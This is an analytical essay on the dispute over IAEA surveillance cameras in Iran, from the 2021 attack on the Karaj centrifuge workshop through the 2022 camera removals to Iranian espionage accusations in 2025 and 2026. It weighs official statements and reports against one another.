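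The monitoring arrangement was already in doubt when the attack took place. According to the IAEA's report of 7 September 2021, the latest extension of the February stopgap expired on 24 June, one day after the attack, and Iran did not answer a letter from Grossi asking about its plans. Iranian officials indicated informally that the equipment was still recording. On 9 July, the agency asked to check the four Karaj cameras, which Iran said it had removed after the attack. It received no reply and asked again on 12 August. On 30 August, Iran answered that inspectors could look at the cameras on the AEOI's premises.

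Inspectors saw the four cameras there on 4 September, 73 days after the attack. They found one destroyed and another severely damaged, while the other two appeared intact. They recovered the storage media from three cameras and put them under seal without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. Two days later, the agency asked Iran to find both parts and explain their absence.

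### The September statement and the refusals

Grossi had tried to arrange a visit to Tehran before he issued that report, but Iran invited him only afterwards, as member states grew more concerned. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes the result as a last-minute deal that Russia arranged with American approval. The joint statement of 12 September allowed inspectors to "service the identified equipment". They serviced it between 20 and 22 September at every location except the Karaj workshop.

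Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether the statement covered the workshop. Iran argued that "servicing" did not include replacing damaged cameras, and that it had excluded these four during the talks in Tehran. According to the IAEA's report of 17 November, Iran first raised this objection on 27 September, and Grossi had made clear to Eslami that the agreement applied everywhere. The published text does not settle the matter, because it does not list the "identified equipment". Iran's reading is defensible, since the workshop had no cameras left to service. But the agreement was meant to preserve a record of Iran's centrifuge programme, so leaving out a workshop that made centrifuge parts would have made little sense.

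Iran's later refusals to admit inspectors count more heavily against it. The IAEA's report of 26 September says the agency offered to install new cameras if the workshop was ready to operate, or otherwise only to confirm that Iran was still refurbishing it and had not restarted production. When inspectors arrived that day, Iran turned them away, and it refused access twice more in October.

Iran refused a visit that involved no cameras, so fear of the cameras cannot explain that refusal. Iran may have distrusted the inspectors as well, or wanted to keep investigators' work private or hide that the workshop was running again. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 16 November in which officials said Iran had resumed work at Karaj and had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The newspaper found no evidence that Iran was diverting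 them to a secret site. The IAEA could not confirm the report, but Grossi said in December that it would be "a logical conclusion" that advanced centrifuges recently installed at Fordow had come from Karaj.

### Iran's changing explanations

Eslami's first explanation, given on 15 September after a meeting with members of parliament, was that the other parties had not kept the nuclear deal and there was therefore "no necessity" for the cameras. The Times of Israel's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removing damaged IAEA monitoring cameras*, an Associated Press report, suggests that he was speaking to a domestic audience. His reason would have applied to every camera the agency operated under the JCPOA, yet three days earlier he had agreed that inspectors could service them. In the same remarks, he said that "terrorist operations" had damaged the Karaj cameras, but he did not suggest that the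 cameras had helped the attackers.

On 26 September, Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, gave a second reason. He wrote on Twitter that the complex was "still under security and judicial investigations", according to EA WorldView (2021). An investigation would be a good reason to keep outsiders away from the scene of an attack, whether or not Iran suspected the agency. It is harder to reconcile with the reported production, which would mean that Iran let workers back into the workshop while keeping inspectors out. Gharibabadi also wrote that Iran's decisions on monitoring equipment rested on "political rather than legal considerations". He meant that Iran had no legal duty to allow the cameras, so he was not admitting that the security concern was invented. The remark does confirm that Iran could have refused the cameras without giving a security reason.

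In early October, Eslami said on state television that Israel had carried out the attack and had specifically targeted the agency's cameras and monitoring equipment. Israel Hayom understood him to be suggesting that Israel wanted to damage Iran's relations with the agency. This is a possible motive, since a gap in the recordings was bound to cause a dispute. But the workshop, which made centrifuge parts, is the more obvious target. The attack tore open a large part of its roof, and two of the four cameras still appeared intact afterwards.

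Iran made its formal accusation on 28 October in a letter that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/964, *Communication dated 28 October 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran wrote that its security and judicial authorities were checking whether "the terrorists" had used the cameras in the attack. It asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that investigators could examine them further.

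In the letter, Iran raised a suspicion but did not claim to have proof. It did not say how the attackers might have used the cameras, name an inspector, or mention a transmitter, an intercepted signal or a leaked picture. In the Chinese edition of the circular, the IAEA's *伊朗伊斯兰共和国常驻国际原子能机构代表团 2021 年 10 月 28 日的信函* (2021), Iran also complains that the agency had failed to condemn three acts of sabotage at Iranian nuclear sites in two years, some of which had damaged the agency's own equipment.

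The October theory is hard to reconcile with the accusation in the letter. If the cameras had been helping Israel, it would have had little reason to target them. The attackers might have used the cameras and then destroyed them to remove the evidence, but Iran did not argue this, and two cameras were apparently left intact. More likely, Iran's officials had not settled on an explanation. That would be understandable during a real investigation, but it means the accusation of 28 October should carry no more weight than the evidence for it, and Iran presented none.

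Iran's treatment of the other cameras also fits poorly with serious alarm. It wrote in the same letter that inspectors had worked on 18 cameras between 20 and 22 September and had serviced an undamaged camera at the Karaj complex. If Iran suspected that the agency's cameras could guide an attack, it had good reason to switch them all off until it had examined one. Instead, it let inspectors install new storage media so that the cameras could keep recording.

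On the other hand, Iran asked for a technical examination, as a host with a sincere fear would be expected to do. It also asked the agency to waive the cameras' immunity, when it could have broken them open. Its investigators may have wanted to rule out the cameras routinely, without thinking the cameras had likely played a part. If so, the letter was accurate, and the later talk of hacked cameras exaggerated their suspicions.

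### The agency's denial

In the report of 17 November, Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea that the cameras had helped anyone attack Karaj. The IAEA's reasons were that the cameras are commercially available, that it verifies them on delivery, and that it maintains continuity of knowledge over them from then on.

This is a good answer to the fear that an outsider tampered with a camera. A camera sold on the open market is unlikely to have been built for use against Iran, and if someone altered it on its way to Vienna, the delivery check might reveal that. After that, the agency's records and seals should show whether anyone had access to the camera before it reached Karaj. These safeguards are imperfect, and the agency does not say in the report how thorough its delivery check is, but an outsider would have to defeat both the check and the seals.

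The argument is much weaker when the host country distrusts the agency itself, because agency staff verify the cameras, apply the seals and keep the records. If Iran suspected that one of them worked for Israel, the staff's assurance that the cameras were clean would not remove the suspicion, because that person might have carried out the check. Iran had voiced this kind of suspicion since at least 2012, when Abbasi spoke of saboteurs inside the agency. Grossi may be right about his staff, but Iran could not verify that from the reasons he gave.

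The reasons also concern only the equipment. A genuine, untampered camera can still harm the host country if someone leaks its pictures. The agency had a stronger reply to that worry, because it had received no recordings from Karaj since 23 February. Oddly, Grossi did not mention this in the paragraph that contains his denial.

His practical offer did more to address Iran's distrust. He refused to waive the cameras' immunity, but agreed that, if Iran asked, its authorities could inspect them in the presence of the agency's inspectors. This would have let Iranian experts look for an unexplained component or a radio signal. The agency did not explain why it would not go further. It probably did not want to set a precedent for handing its property to a national court. It also had a technical reason for caution, because a state that can dismantle a surveillance camera without supervision may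 learn how to defeat other cameras.

A supervised inspection would have been a start, though it might not have satisfied investigators who wanted to cut open a chip or take the camera to a laboratory. Two of the four original cameras appeared to be in good condition. By November, both the agency and the AEOI had placed seals on the three surviving cameras and the remains of the fourth, so Iran could not examine them without involving the agency or breaking a seal. Iran had already had sole possession of them for more than ten weeks before the inspectors' visit.

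### Whether the monitoring could have guided the attackers

There is little reliable information about how the attackers struck. Israel Hayom cites reports that they used unmanned aircraft, and *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'* (Sinaiee, 2021) describes the attack as a drone strike that many attribute to Israel. Israel has not claimed responsibility. Iran has not published the results of its investigation, and no public account establishes where the attackers got their information.

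Israel National News cites a New York Times report in which officials said that the TESA factory was on a list of targets that Israel presented to the Trump administration in early 2020. If this is correct, Israel had identified the factory more than a year before the attack. The list does not establish how Israel learned of the factory, and the date alone does not rule out a leak from the IAEA, because the agency was still receiving pictures from its cameras in Iran in early 2020.

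Pictures taken after 23 February 2021 are the easiest to rule out as a source of intelligence for the attack, because they stayed in Iran in encrypted form. Anyone who could enter the workshop and remove a storage medium would have learned more by looking around.

The agency did receive earlier pictures, and a dishonest employee could in principle have passed them on. They would have shown which machines stood where inside the workshop and when people worked, which might help someone planning to place a bomb next to a particular machine. They would be much less useful for an attack from the air, which mainly requires the building's location and some idea of which part matters. A satellite image shows the location, and a worker, a supplier or an intercepted order could reveal which part matters. Even the newest pictures were four months old by the day of the attack, although a workshop's layout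 may not change much in that time.

Inspectors could have supplied similar information from memory. On 17 December, Grossi tried to reassure journalists that the agency could reconstruct what had happened during the gap in monitoring. *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (Khera, 2021) quotes him calling Karaj "a facility we know very well" and adding that his staff knew the equipment there. This knowledge would be useful to an attacker, and encryption cannot protect it. Iran could reject an inspector it suspected, but Iran accused none in its letter. There is no evidence that inspectors were the source.

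A hidden transmitter would have got around the rule that recordings stayed in Iran. It could have sent pictures to a nearby receiver or acted as a beacon for a drone. Neither would have helped much in attacking a large, fixed building. The attackers might have learned from live pictures when the workshop was empty, or whether a certain machine was in place, but they could also have watched the entrance or asked someone who worked there. A small drone would probably have needed a crew fairly close by, who could have watched the building themselves.

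Iran also had good opportunities to find a transmitter. Its technicians could have searched for radio signals while the cameras were running, and it held two apparently intact cameras from the workshop throughout July and August. It could have tested those two for a signal without leaving the traces that opening them would have left. Iran has never announced that it detected one. If a transmitter was in the destroyed camera, the evidence may have been destroyed too, though anyone planning the attack could not have relied on that.

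Hacking the cameras remotely would have required a connection to the outside, and Grossi denied in December that they could send data remotely. His letter to Iran of 16 August supports this. According to the IAEA's September report, he wrote that equipment that "does not regularly transmit data" to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months, and he applied that limit to the equipment in Iran. He was arguing about access, more than two months before Iran's formal accusation, so he had no obvious reason to misdescribe the equipment. Without a connection, an attacker could not have broken into a camera over the internet but could still have tampered with one by hand.

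It is therefore very unlikely that the cameras guided the attack. An earlier leak of pictures or of an inspector's knowledge is possible, but Iran has not shown that one occurred, and the attackers did not need it. Iran's official accusation in October focused on the cameras, which were the least useful of the possible sources to an attacker in June 2021.

### The December deal

Grossi went to Tehran on 23 November but could not resolve the dispute. The United States then threatened to call a special meeting of the Board of Governors if Iran did not give the agency access before the end of the year (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). The Board could have censured Iran during negotiations over sanctions.

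On 15 December, Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement. According to the IAEA's report that day, the agency would give Iran a sample camera and technical information on 19 December, and Iran's security and judicial officials would analyse the camera with inspectors present. The agency would replace the Karaj cameras before the end of the month. The two sides also promised to keep working on other unresolved safeguards questions.

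Behrouz Kamalvandi, the AEOI's spokesman, said that Iran had authorised the new cameras only after three security conditions had been met. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) lists the conditions, which he described on state television: investigations into the sabotage, a condemnation by the agency, and a technical and security inspection of the cameras before installation.

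This was only partly true. IRNA's *AEOI spokesman* (2021), a report by Iran's state news agency, cites Nournews as saying Iran had completed the "main part" of its investigations, so some work apparently remained. The technical inspection began on the day Kamalvandi spoke, four days after the deal. Nournews also said the IAEA had condemned the sabotage, but the IAEA's account of the deal contains no condemnation. In September, Grossi had called the loss of data a negative development, and The Jerusalem Post wrote in *Mossad may have destroyed some IAEA equipment at Karaj* that he seemed to disapprove of attacks on Iranian sites. That falls well short of the clear condemnation Iran had demanded in its letter.

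Eslami gave a more political reason. According to Sinaiee, he said on 16 December that Iran had agreed so as not to give "excuses to enemies" who wanted to stop its negotiators from getting sanctions lifted. The hardline newspaper Kayhan attacked the deal as a gift to Britain, France and Germany, and accused the agency of leading the propaganda against Iran. It also objected that Iran had made a concession before winning anything in the sanctions talks, which suggests that Iran's hardliners, too, saw the cameras as something to trade.

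### The examination of the sample camera

Kamalvandi said that Iran could not open the agency's cameras without the agency's consent, so the two sides had agreed on a sample camera. The agency's experts would answer technical questions from Iranian security officials. Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* (2021) reports that Grossi said other countries also routinely check new cameras before installation. If so, Iran's request was fairly ordinary, and the agency could have offered the check as soon as the dispute began.

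The examination began on 19 December, and the IAEA installed the new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. In its report of 3 March 2022, the agency confirmed both steps and said it had replaced the storage media in all its JCPOA cameras. The IAEA did not report what Iran's experts had found, and Iran does not appear to have published a finding.

Iran's silence is some evidence of what its experts found. Kamalvandi had said that the new cameras would be installed only after a careful review, and they were installed. A hidden transmitter would have vindicated Iran before the whole Board, so Iran would have had every reason to announce it. Most likely, its experts found nothing alarming, or nothing they could demonstrate. Iran may have preferred not to say so publicly because it had spent the autumn suggesting the opposite.

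But the examination could not establish what had happened on 23 June. The agency supplied the sample, and a clean sample does not prove that another camera was clean six months earlier. A host that suspected the agency of planting a device would expect it to supply a clean camera for the test. The sealed cameras from the workshop, especially the two that appeared intact, were better evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera* reports that Nournews referred to completed judicial and security checks on "the affected cameras", but neither side has published details of such checks. There is also no public sign that Iran accepted Grossi's November offer to inspect those cameras jointly.

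### The missing storage medium

The December deal did not resolve what had happened to the destroyed camera's storage medium. Asked on 17 December whether it could have vanished in the attack, Grossi said, "We have doubts about that." He hoped Iran would provide an answer. An AEOI official replied through Nournews that the sabotage had destroyed the storage medium. Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) reports that the official also blamed the agency for failing to prevent attacks on its members. This complaint is unreasonable, since the agency has no force to guard a workshop and Iran was responsible for the building's security.

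Iran's reply about the storage medium could be true. An explosion or fire that wrecked the camera could also have destroyed a small memory card, and workers clearing the rubble might have thrown away what was left. But the agency found no fragments of either the card or the larger recording unit among the remains that Iran showed it. Inspectors saw those remains on AEOI premises, not in the workshop, so they depended on what Iran had collected. Iran has offered no photographs of the scene and no account of who gathered the pieces, either of which would have made its explanation more convincing.

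Grossi's August letter set 24 August as the end of the three-month service period, which implies that inspectors had last serviced the equipment around 24 May. If they serviced the equipment at the Karaj workshop then, the lost card held about one month of pictures. But Davenport writes that inspectors had not had access to Karaj since February, in which case the card may have held up to four months of pictures.

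Iran could have had a motive to remove the card, which might have shown how many rotor tubes and bellows the workshop had made before the attack, or that the camera kept working afterwards. Yet Iran let the agency seal the cards from the other three cameras, which recorded the same workshop. Losing one card would have helped hide production only if its camera covered something the others missed. Iran knew where the camera pointed, but the encryption would have stopped it from checking what the card contained before deciding whether to hide it.

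Neither explanation is proven, but the burden is on Iran because it had sole control of the cameras from the attack until 4 September. The missing recording unit also weakens Iran's accusation against the agency. If someone had tampered with the destroyed camera, an investigator would want to examine that unit among the first parts. Without it, Iran cannot expect others to accept that the camera was suspicious.

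The agency eventually treated the data as lost. In a report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA wrote that it could not be certain that Iran had made no parts at Karaj before the new cameras arrived in December. It added that even with every remaining recording, it could never fully establish how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran had produced since February 2021. The dispute therefore left some uncertainty about Iran's centrifuge stock, which benefited Iran whether or not it had intended this.

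### The new cameras at Natanz

The replacement cameras at Karaj ran for about three weeks. On 19 January 2022, Iran told the agency that it would make centrifuge parts in Esfahan instead. Inspectors put seals on the Karaj machines on 22 January, removed the cameras, and installed others in the new Esfahan workshop two days later. By 4 April, Iran had moved the sealed machines from Karaj to Natanz, according to the IAEA's report of 6 April.

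Kamalvandi said Iran had moved the machines to a safer place because of the attack. Press TV's *Iran transfers centrifuge machines from Karaj to Natanz for security reasons* (2022) quotes him as saying that Iran "had to tighten security measures". The move suggests that Iran's security planners were worried about the Karaj building and its surroundings, because if the agency's cameras had been their main concern, moving the machines would not have helped unless they also kept the cameras out.

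On 9 April, Iran asked the agency to install cameras to monitor the machines at Natanz, the location it had chosen for its safety. Less than six months earlier, it had suggested that such cameras might have helped the attackers. Inspectors finished the installation on 12 April and only then removed their seals from the machines, the IAEA reported two days later. Iran told the agency that production would start on 13 April.

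Iran made the request partly under pressure. The machines could not run while the agency's seals were on them, and breaking the seals would have caused another confrontation during the sanctions talks. To restart production without a confrontation, Iran had to accept cameras. It also kept the recordings, so it could consider the arrangement safe if it trusted that the cameras had no transmitter. The examination in December may have given it that confidence.

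These reasons explain why a government with some remaining doubts might have asked for the cameras, but not why one that believed the cameras had guided the attack on Karaj would have done so. Iran's investigators may well have had sincere questions about the equipment in autumn 2021. By April 2022, either they had an answer that Iran chose not to publish, or Iran's leaders did not consider the danger serious enough to delay production.

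## The removal of 27 cameras in June 2022

The new cameras at Natanz ran for about two months. Between 9 and 11 June 2022, inspectors removed them at Iran's request, along with all the other equipment that the IAEA used in Iran to monitor the JCPOA. Iranian officials said at the time that they wanted the equipment removed because the agency had shown no gratitude for their cooperation. They did not give security as the reason, although Iran had suggested the previous autumn that saboteurs might have used such cameras.

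### From the first switch-off to the last removal

The dispute that week was over traces of processed uranium that inspectors had found at three places Iran had never declared. On 30 May, Grossi reported that Iran had not credibly explained them. *IAEA Board Rebukes Iran* (Davenport, 2022) dates the suspected activities to before 2004, when Iran had an organised weapons programme. On 7 June, the United States, Britain, France and Germany submitted a draft resolution to the Board of Governors. Press TV's *Iran mulls 'additional measures' after turning off IAEA cameras, committed to safeguards* (2022) reports that Iran's foreign ministry had said a day earlier that its response would depend on what the Board did.

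On 8 June, the AEOI announced that it was cutting off an enrichment monitor and a flow meter, and its spokesman, Kamalvandi, went to a nuclear facility to watch two cameras being shut down. AFP's *Iran disconnects nuclear site cameras as IAEA censure adopted* (2022) reports that the Board passed the resolution hours later. Thirty members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and three abstained. The resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), does not mention the cameras. It expresses "profound concern" that Iran's "insufficient substantive cooperation" had left the questions about the three places open.

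Iran told the agency in a letter the same day that the cameras and both instruments "will be removed" and asked for inspectors to be present. Grossi said the next day that he had received the letter "last night". According to the IAEA, inspectors started the removals on 9 June at the Tehran Research Centre and at two workshops for centrifuge parts in Esfahan. They removed the cameras over stored centrifuges on 10 June and the flow meter at the Khondab heavy water plant on 11 June.

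The timing suggests that Iran made a threat and then carried it out. Before the vote, it switched off a few devices, and Kamalvandi said on state television that "other measures are being considered". After the vote, Iran had all the monitoring equipment not required by its safeguards agreement removed.

### The equipment and what it measured

The inspectors removed 27 cameras and the two instruments and stored them under IAEA seals at the sites where they had been used. The recordings also stayed in Iran under seal. RFE/RL's *Iran Seals Cameras Installed At Nuclear Facilities By UN Watchdog* (2022) cites an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran had collected and sealed the cameras, but Eslami himself said that the IAEA had done both, according to China Daily (2022). The difference matters because the IAEA can place more trust in recordings that its own inspectors sealed.

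The on-line enrichment monitor, which measured the share of uranium-235 in the gas, could detect enrichment above Iran's declared level at the main Natanz enrichment plant before an inspector took a sample. But in 2022 this plant enriched uranium only up to 5%. Iran was producing its 60% uranium, which is much closer to weapons grade, in a smaller pilot plant at Natanz, where inspectors continued to verify it.

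The flow meter at Khondab allowed the agency to work out how much heavy water Iran was making. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, the other main material for nuclear weapons besides enriched uranium. The meter had nothing to do with enrichment, although *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes both instruments as monitoring uranium gas.

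At his press conference on 9 June, Grossi said that systems that measure flows or enriched material "can send this information online to us", according to *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, a partial transcript from the United States Institute of Peace. His remark bears on Iran's wider fear of data leaving the country. He was explaining the technology in general, so he may not have meant that the units in Iran had such a link. Still, the remark makes it more likely that they had sent readings to Vienna before February 2021, when the agency lost access to their data. A spy with such readings would have learned how the plants were performing, but not what the buildings looked like inside.

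| Equipment | Removed in June 2022 | Situation in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in the Esfahan centrifuge workshops | 9 June | Cameras back since May 2023, but the agency could not see the recordings |
| Cameras at the Tehran Research Centre | 9 June | No return reported |
| Cameras over stored centrifuges | 10 June | No monitoring |
| Enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant | Between 9 and 11 June | No return reported |
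| Flow meter at Khondab | 11 June | No monitoring |

### How many cameras stayed

The AEOI played down the cut, saying that more than 80% of the IAEA's cameras came under the safeguards agreement and would keep working, according to IRNA's *Iran Stops IAEA’s Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (2022). Grossi's figures put the remaining share lower, between 60% and 64%. He said 27 cameras would be removed and "40 something" would stay. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* identifies those staying as the cameras under the safeguards agreement.

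For the AEOI's percentage to be right, either the IAEA had more than 108 safeguards cameras in Iran or no more than about a dozen of its cameras were voluntary. Grossi was vague about how many would stay, but he is very unlikely to have missed 60 cameras. The second possibility conflicts with Iran's letter of October 2021, in which it said that inspectors had serviced 18 cameras under the stopgap arrangement. The AEOI may have counted differently, but it did not publish its method, and its statement gave no number of cameras. It most likely exaggerated to reassure foreign governments, though a majority of the cameras did stay.

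### The gap in the centrifuge records

The removal made little immediate difference to what the agency could see, because Iran was already withholding the recordings. But the agency could no longer expect to fill the gap later, since Iran would have no new footage to hand over if the nuclear deal was restored.

Without the cameras, inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the enrichment halls, but not the parts that left the workshops. On 31 August 2022, the IAEA verified 46 working cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, at the main Natanz plant. Suppose Iran declared parts for 1,000 centrifuges, and inspectors found 900 machines in the halls and parts for another 100 in storage. These figures would agree even if the workshops had made parts for 1,200. The undeclared parts would be more than enough for a cascade like the two at Fordow, which had 166 advanced machines each. Recordings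 from the workshops would give inspectors an independent count to compare with Iran's declaration.

The Karaj attack had already damaged this record, but on 9 June the agency wrote that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment returned within three to four weeks. Grossi told journalists that after that, the gap would be "a fatal blow" to the nuclear deal, because the agency could no longer tell the parties how many centrifuges Iran had at the start. The equipment had not returned when that deadline passed in July.

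The agency then became steadily more pessimistic. In September 2022, it expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran supplied all its records. In its November report, the IAEA (2022) warned of a significant impact on its ability to restore continuity of knowledge. By 31 May 2023, it had concluded that it would not be able to restore that continuity for centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate. It would have to establish a new baseline, and could not rule out that Iran had meanwhile produced significantly more than inspectors had previously observed. The agency did not claim that Iran had done so, but nobody can now prove that it did not, and this uncertainty would affect any future deal that limits centrifuges.

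The agency could in principle recover the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 if the sealed storage media survived. It has no recordings from the workshops for the next 11 months.

### The partial return in 2023

In July 2022, Eslami initially said that the cameras would stay off until the other parties honoured the nuclear deal, according to Tasnim's *Iran to Keep IAEA Cameras Switched Off until JCPOA Revival*. Ten days later, he was asked whether the cameras would go back on if the deal were revived. He replied that this would happen only once all accusations against Iran had been withdrawn, according to IRNA's *Nuclear chief says Iran will turn on cameras after accusations withdrawn* (2022).

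Neither condition had been met when some cameras returned. In January 2023, inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, and centrifuges connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Grossi and Eslami agreed a joint statement on 4 March, and the agency installed cameras in the Esfahan workshops on 2 and 3 May. Kamalvandi put their number at ten, according to Iran International's *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site*. *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Grossi described the return of the equipment as a "deescalation".

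The new cameras only stopped the gap from growing at the places they covered. In September 2023, the IAEA reported that it had no access to their recordings and still had no equipment at the Khondab heavy water plant. It judged from commercial satellite images that the plant was running, but could not tell from them how much heavy water the plant made.

Iran also let the agency install new enrichment monitors at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant. An AFP report on SpaceWar treats them as a return of equipment from the 2015 deal, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2023) explains that the agency installed them under the safeguards agreement. The monitors strengthened inspections that Iran was legally bound to accept, but did not restore the missing centrifuge records. The institute adds that Grossi expected the monitors to alert the agency to changes in enrichment in "real-time".

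### Retaliation or a security measure

On 8 June, the AEOI explained that Iran had let the voluntary cameras run as a "goodwill gesture", which the IAEA had not "appreciated" but treated as an "obligation". Kamalvandi repeated the complaint on television and added that the shutdown followed the December 2020 law on sanctions. The next day, Iran issued a statement condemning the resolution as "political, wrong and unconstructive" (Iran Watch, *Iran Issues a Statement*, 2022). In July, Eslami argued that there was no reason to keep the cameras because they were supposed to clear Iran of accusations that its critics were still making (IANS, 2022).

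No Iranian official appears to have claimed that summer that the cameras were used for spying or had helped saboteurs. Iran did speak of sabotage in those weeks, but to explain the uranium traces. According to the Arms Control Association, it told the agency that "third party sabotage" might have contaminated the three places, and offered no evidence. Eslami also called the documents behind the investigation fakes supplied by Iran's enemies. At the press conference, a journalist told Grossi that Iranian officials had linked the resolution to his recent trip to Israel, and Grossi dismissed the idea as strange. All three complaints concern the evidence against Iran or the agency's independence.

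Iran could have made a good security argument for removing the cameras. The Associated Press mentions a series of recent killings of Iranian officials, including a colonel shot in his car, that many suspected Israel of carrying out. The attack at Karaj had happened less than a year earlier. An accusation of spying might have won Iran more sympathy than its complaint about ingratitude.

Iran did not need a security reason to end voluntary monitoring that went beyond the safeguards agreement, and Grossi did not call the removal a breach. But this does not explain why Iran ended the monitoring on the day of the Board's vote, after accepting the cameras for more than a year while it kept the recordings.

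The choice of cameras is weak evidence of Iran's motive. A government that feared all the agency's cameras but did not want to violate the treaty might also remove only the voluntary ones, and some of these watched workshops of the kind that attackers had hit at Karaj. But fear of sabotage does not explain why Iran also removed a flow meter at a heavy water plant, or why Eslami offered to switch the cameras back on if other governments met conditions that had nothing to do with security.

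Iran also missed an obvious chance to investigate when all 27 cameras were out of use. It could have taken up Grossi's offer of November 2021 and examined the used cameras jointly with inspectors. The agency's reports on the removal mention no request for a joint examination. Iran let the inspectors seal and store the cameras, and it accepted new ones less than a year later.

Concealment is a more plausible hidden motive. On 9 June, Iran was planning two more cascades of advanced centrifuges at Natanz, and Grossi warned that without cameras it could make centrifuges and send them to unknown locations. Iran may have welcomed the extra secrecy even if it removed the cameras in retaliation, but nobody has shown that it used the gap in monitoring to hide centrifuges.

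Iran removed the cameras in open retaliation for the Board's censure and to put pressure on the governments negotiating over the nuclear deal, so the removal does not belong among the sabotage allegations. Davenport observes that it had no effect on the investigation into the three places, which was the subject of the resolution. It mainly harmed the negotiations, because the parties needed the centrifuge records to restore the deal. It also did not deter the Board, which passed another resolution against Iran that November.

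Iranian politicians did link cameras to spying three years later. On 28 June 2025, days after a war with Israel, the vice speaker of parliament, Hamid Reza Haji Babaei, announced that Iran would no longer allow the agency's cameras at its nuclear facilities. According to Eghtesad Online's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025), he justified the ban by saying that sensitive data about the sites had turned up in documents obtained from Israel.

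## The documents Iran says it took from Israel, and the wars of 2025 and 2026

The documents that Haji Babaei cited had first made news three weeks earlier, on 7 June 2025, when Iranian media announced that the country's intelligence service had obtained a secret Israeli nuclear archive. Within days, they reported that the archive proved the IAEA was working for Israel. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iranian officials have made many accusations against the agency since then, but most repeat a few original statements.

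| Claim | First source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agency secretly gave Iran's confidential letters to Israel | Fars, citing an unnamed intelligence source, 10 June 2025 | Unsupported |
| The agency gave Israel the names of scientists | The same Fars report | Unsupported |
| Grossi took orders from Israel | Tasnim, 12 June 2025 | The published pages do not support it |
| Inspectors hid microchips in their shoes | Mahmoud Nabavian, member of parliament, 12 July 2025 | Very unlikely as stated |
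| IAEA information guided a strike on a test room | Eslami, 16 November 2025 | Possible but unsupported |
| The agency's findings served to justify the attacks | Iran's foreign ministry, June 2025 | Partly true, but not a claim of espionage |
| Grossi made public where nuclear material was | Iran's mission in Vienna, March 2026 | Unresolved, with a serious legal argument behind it |
| Grossi passes information to Iran's enemies | Eslami, November 2026 | Unsupported as a claim of secret leaks |

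### The pages released in June 2025

Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, promised on 8 June to publish the archive soon. The next day, before any pages had appeared, Grossi said that he had seen only press reports, but that the material "seems to refer to Soreq", an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects. Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* treats this as confirmation of the theft. That overstates his remark, since he did not say how he knew or whether he had seen any of the documents.

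On 10 June, Fars used the archive to support an accusation against the IAEA. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reports that Fars quoted an Iranian intelligence source, who said the agency had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence through secret channels.

The Iranian outlet IranView24 published the first pages on 12 June, and they contain far less than this description suggests. One is a letter from Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the agency, asking Grossi for a meeting. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates her request to 10 May 2016. Others are emails about a panel discussion at the University of Washington. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* quotes one in which Zafary-Odiz is uncomfortable about sitting beside an academic who would discuss Israel's nuclear programme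 while she, as an official, ignored it. IranView24 claimed that a correspondent called "Ali" represented the IAEA, but JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no evidence for this. The Jerusalem Post adds that the release included public records of Grossi's visits to Israel.

Nobody outside Iran appears to have authenticated the pages. In Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025), Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the human rights organisation Miaan Group, doubted them because Iran had released screenshots, which lack the original files' metadata, because the page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script, and because Iranian hackers had broken into academics' accounts before. The emails could also be genuine but taken from a hacked account rather than an Israeli archive.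 A forger who wanted to ruin Grossi would probably have invented something worse than a request for a meeting. Even if every page is genuine, none supports what Fars claimed.

If the archive contained Iran's confidential letters, Iran could have published one showing its Israeli filing marks, with the sensitive parts blacked out. It does not appear to have done so. Khatib presented more material on state television on 24 September 2025. According to Iran International (2025), it consisted of footage from Israeli nuclear sites and details of 189 Israeli scientists and officials, which concern Israel's programme rather than the IAEA's conduct.

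An Iranian letter in an Israeli file would also not show how Israel got it. Israel is a member of the IAEA and lawfully receives many of its documents, but it could have stolen the letter from the agency, another government or an office in Tehran.

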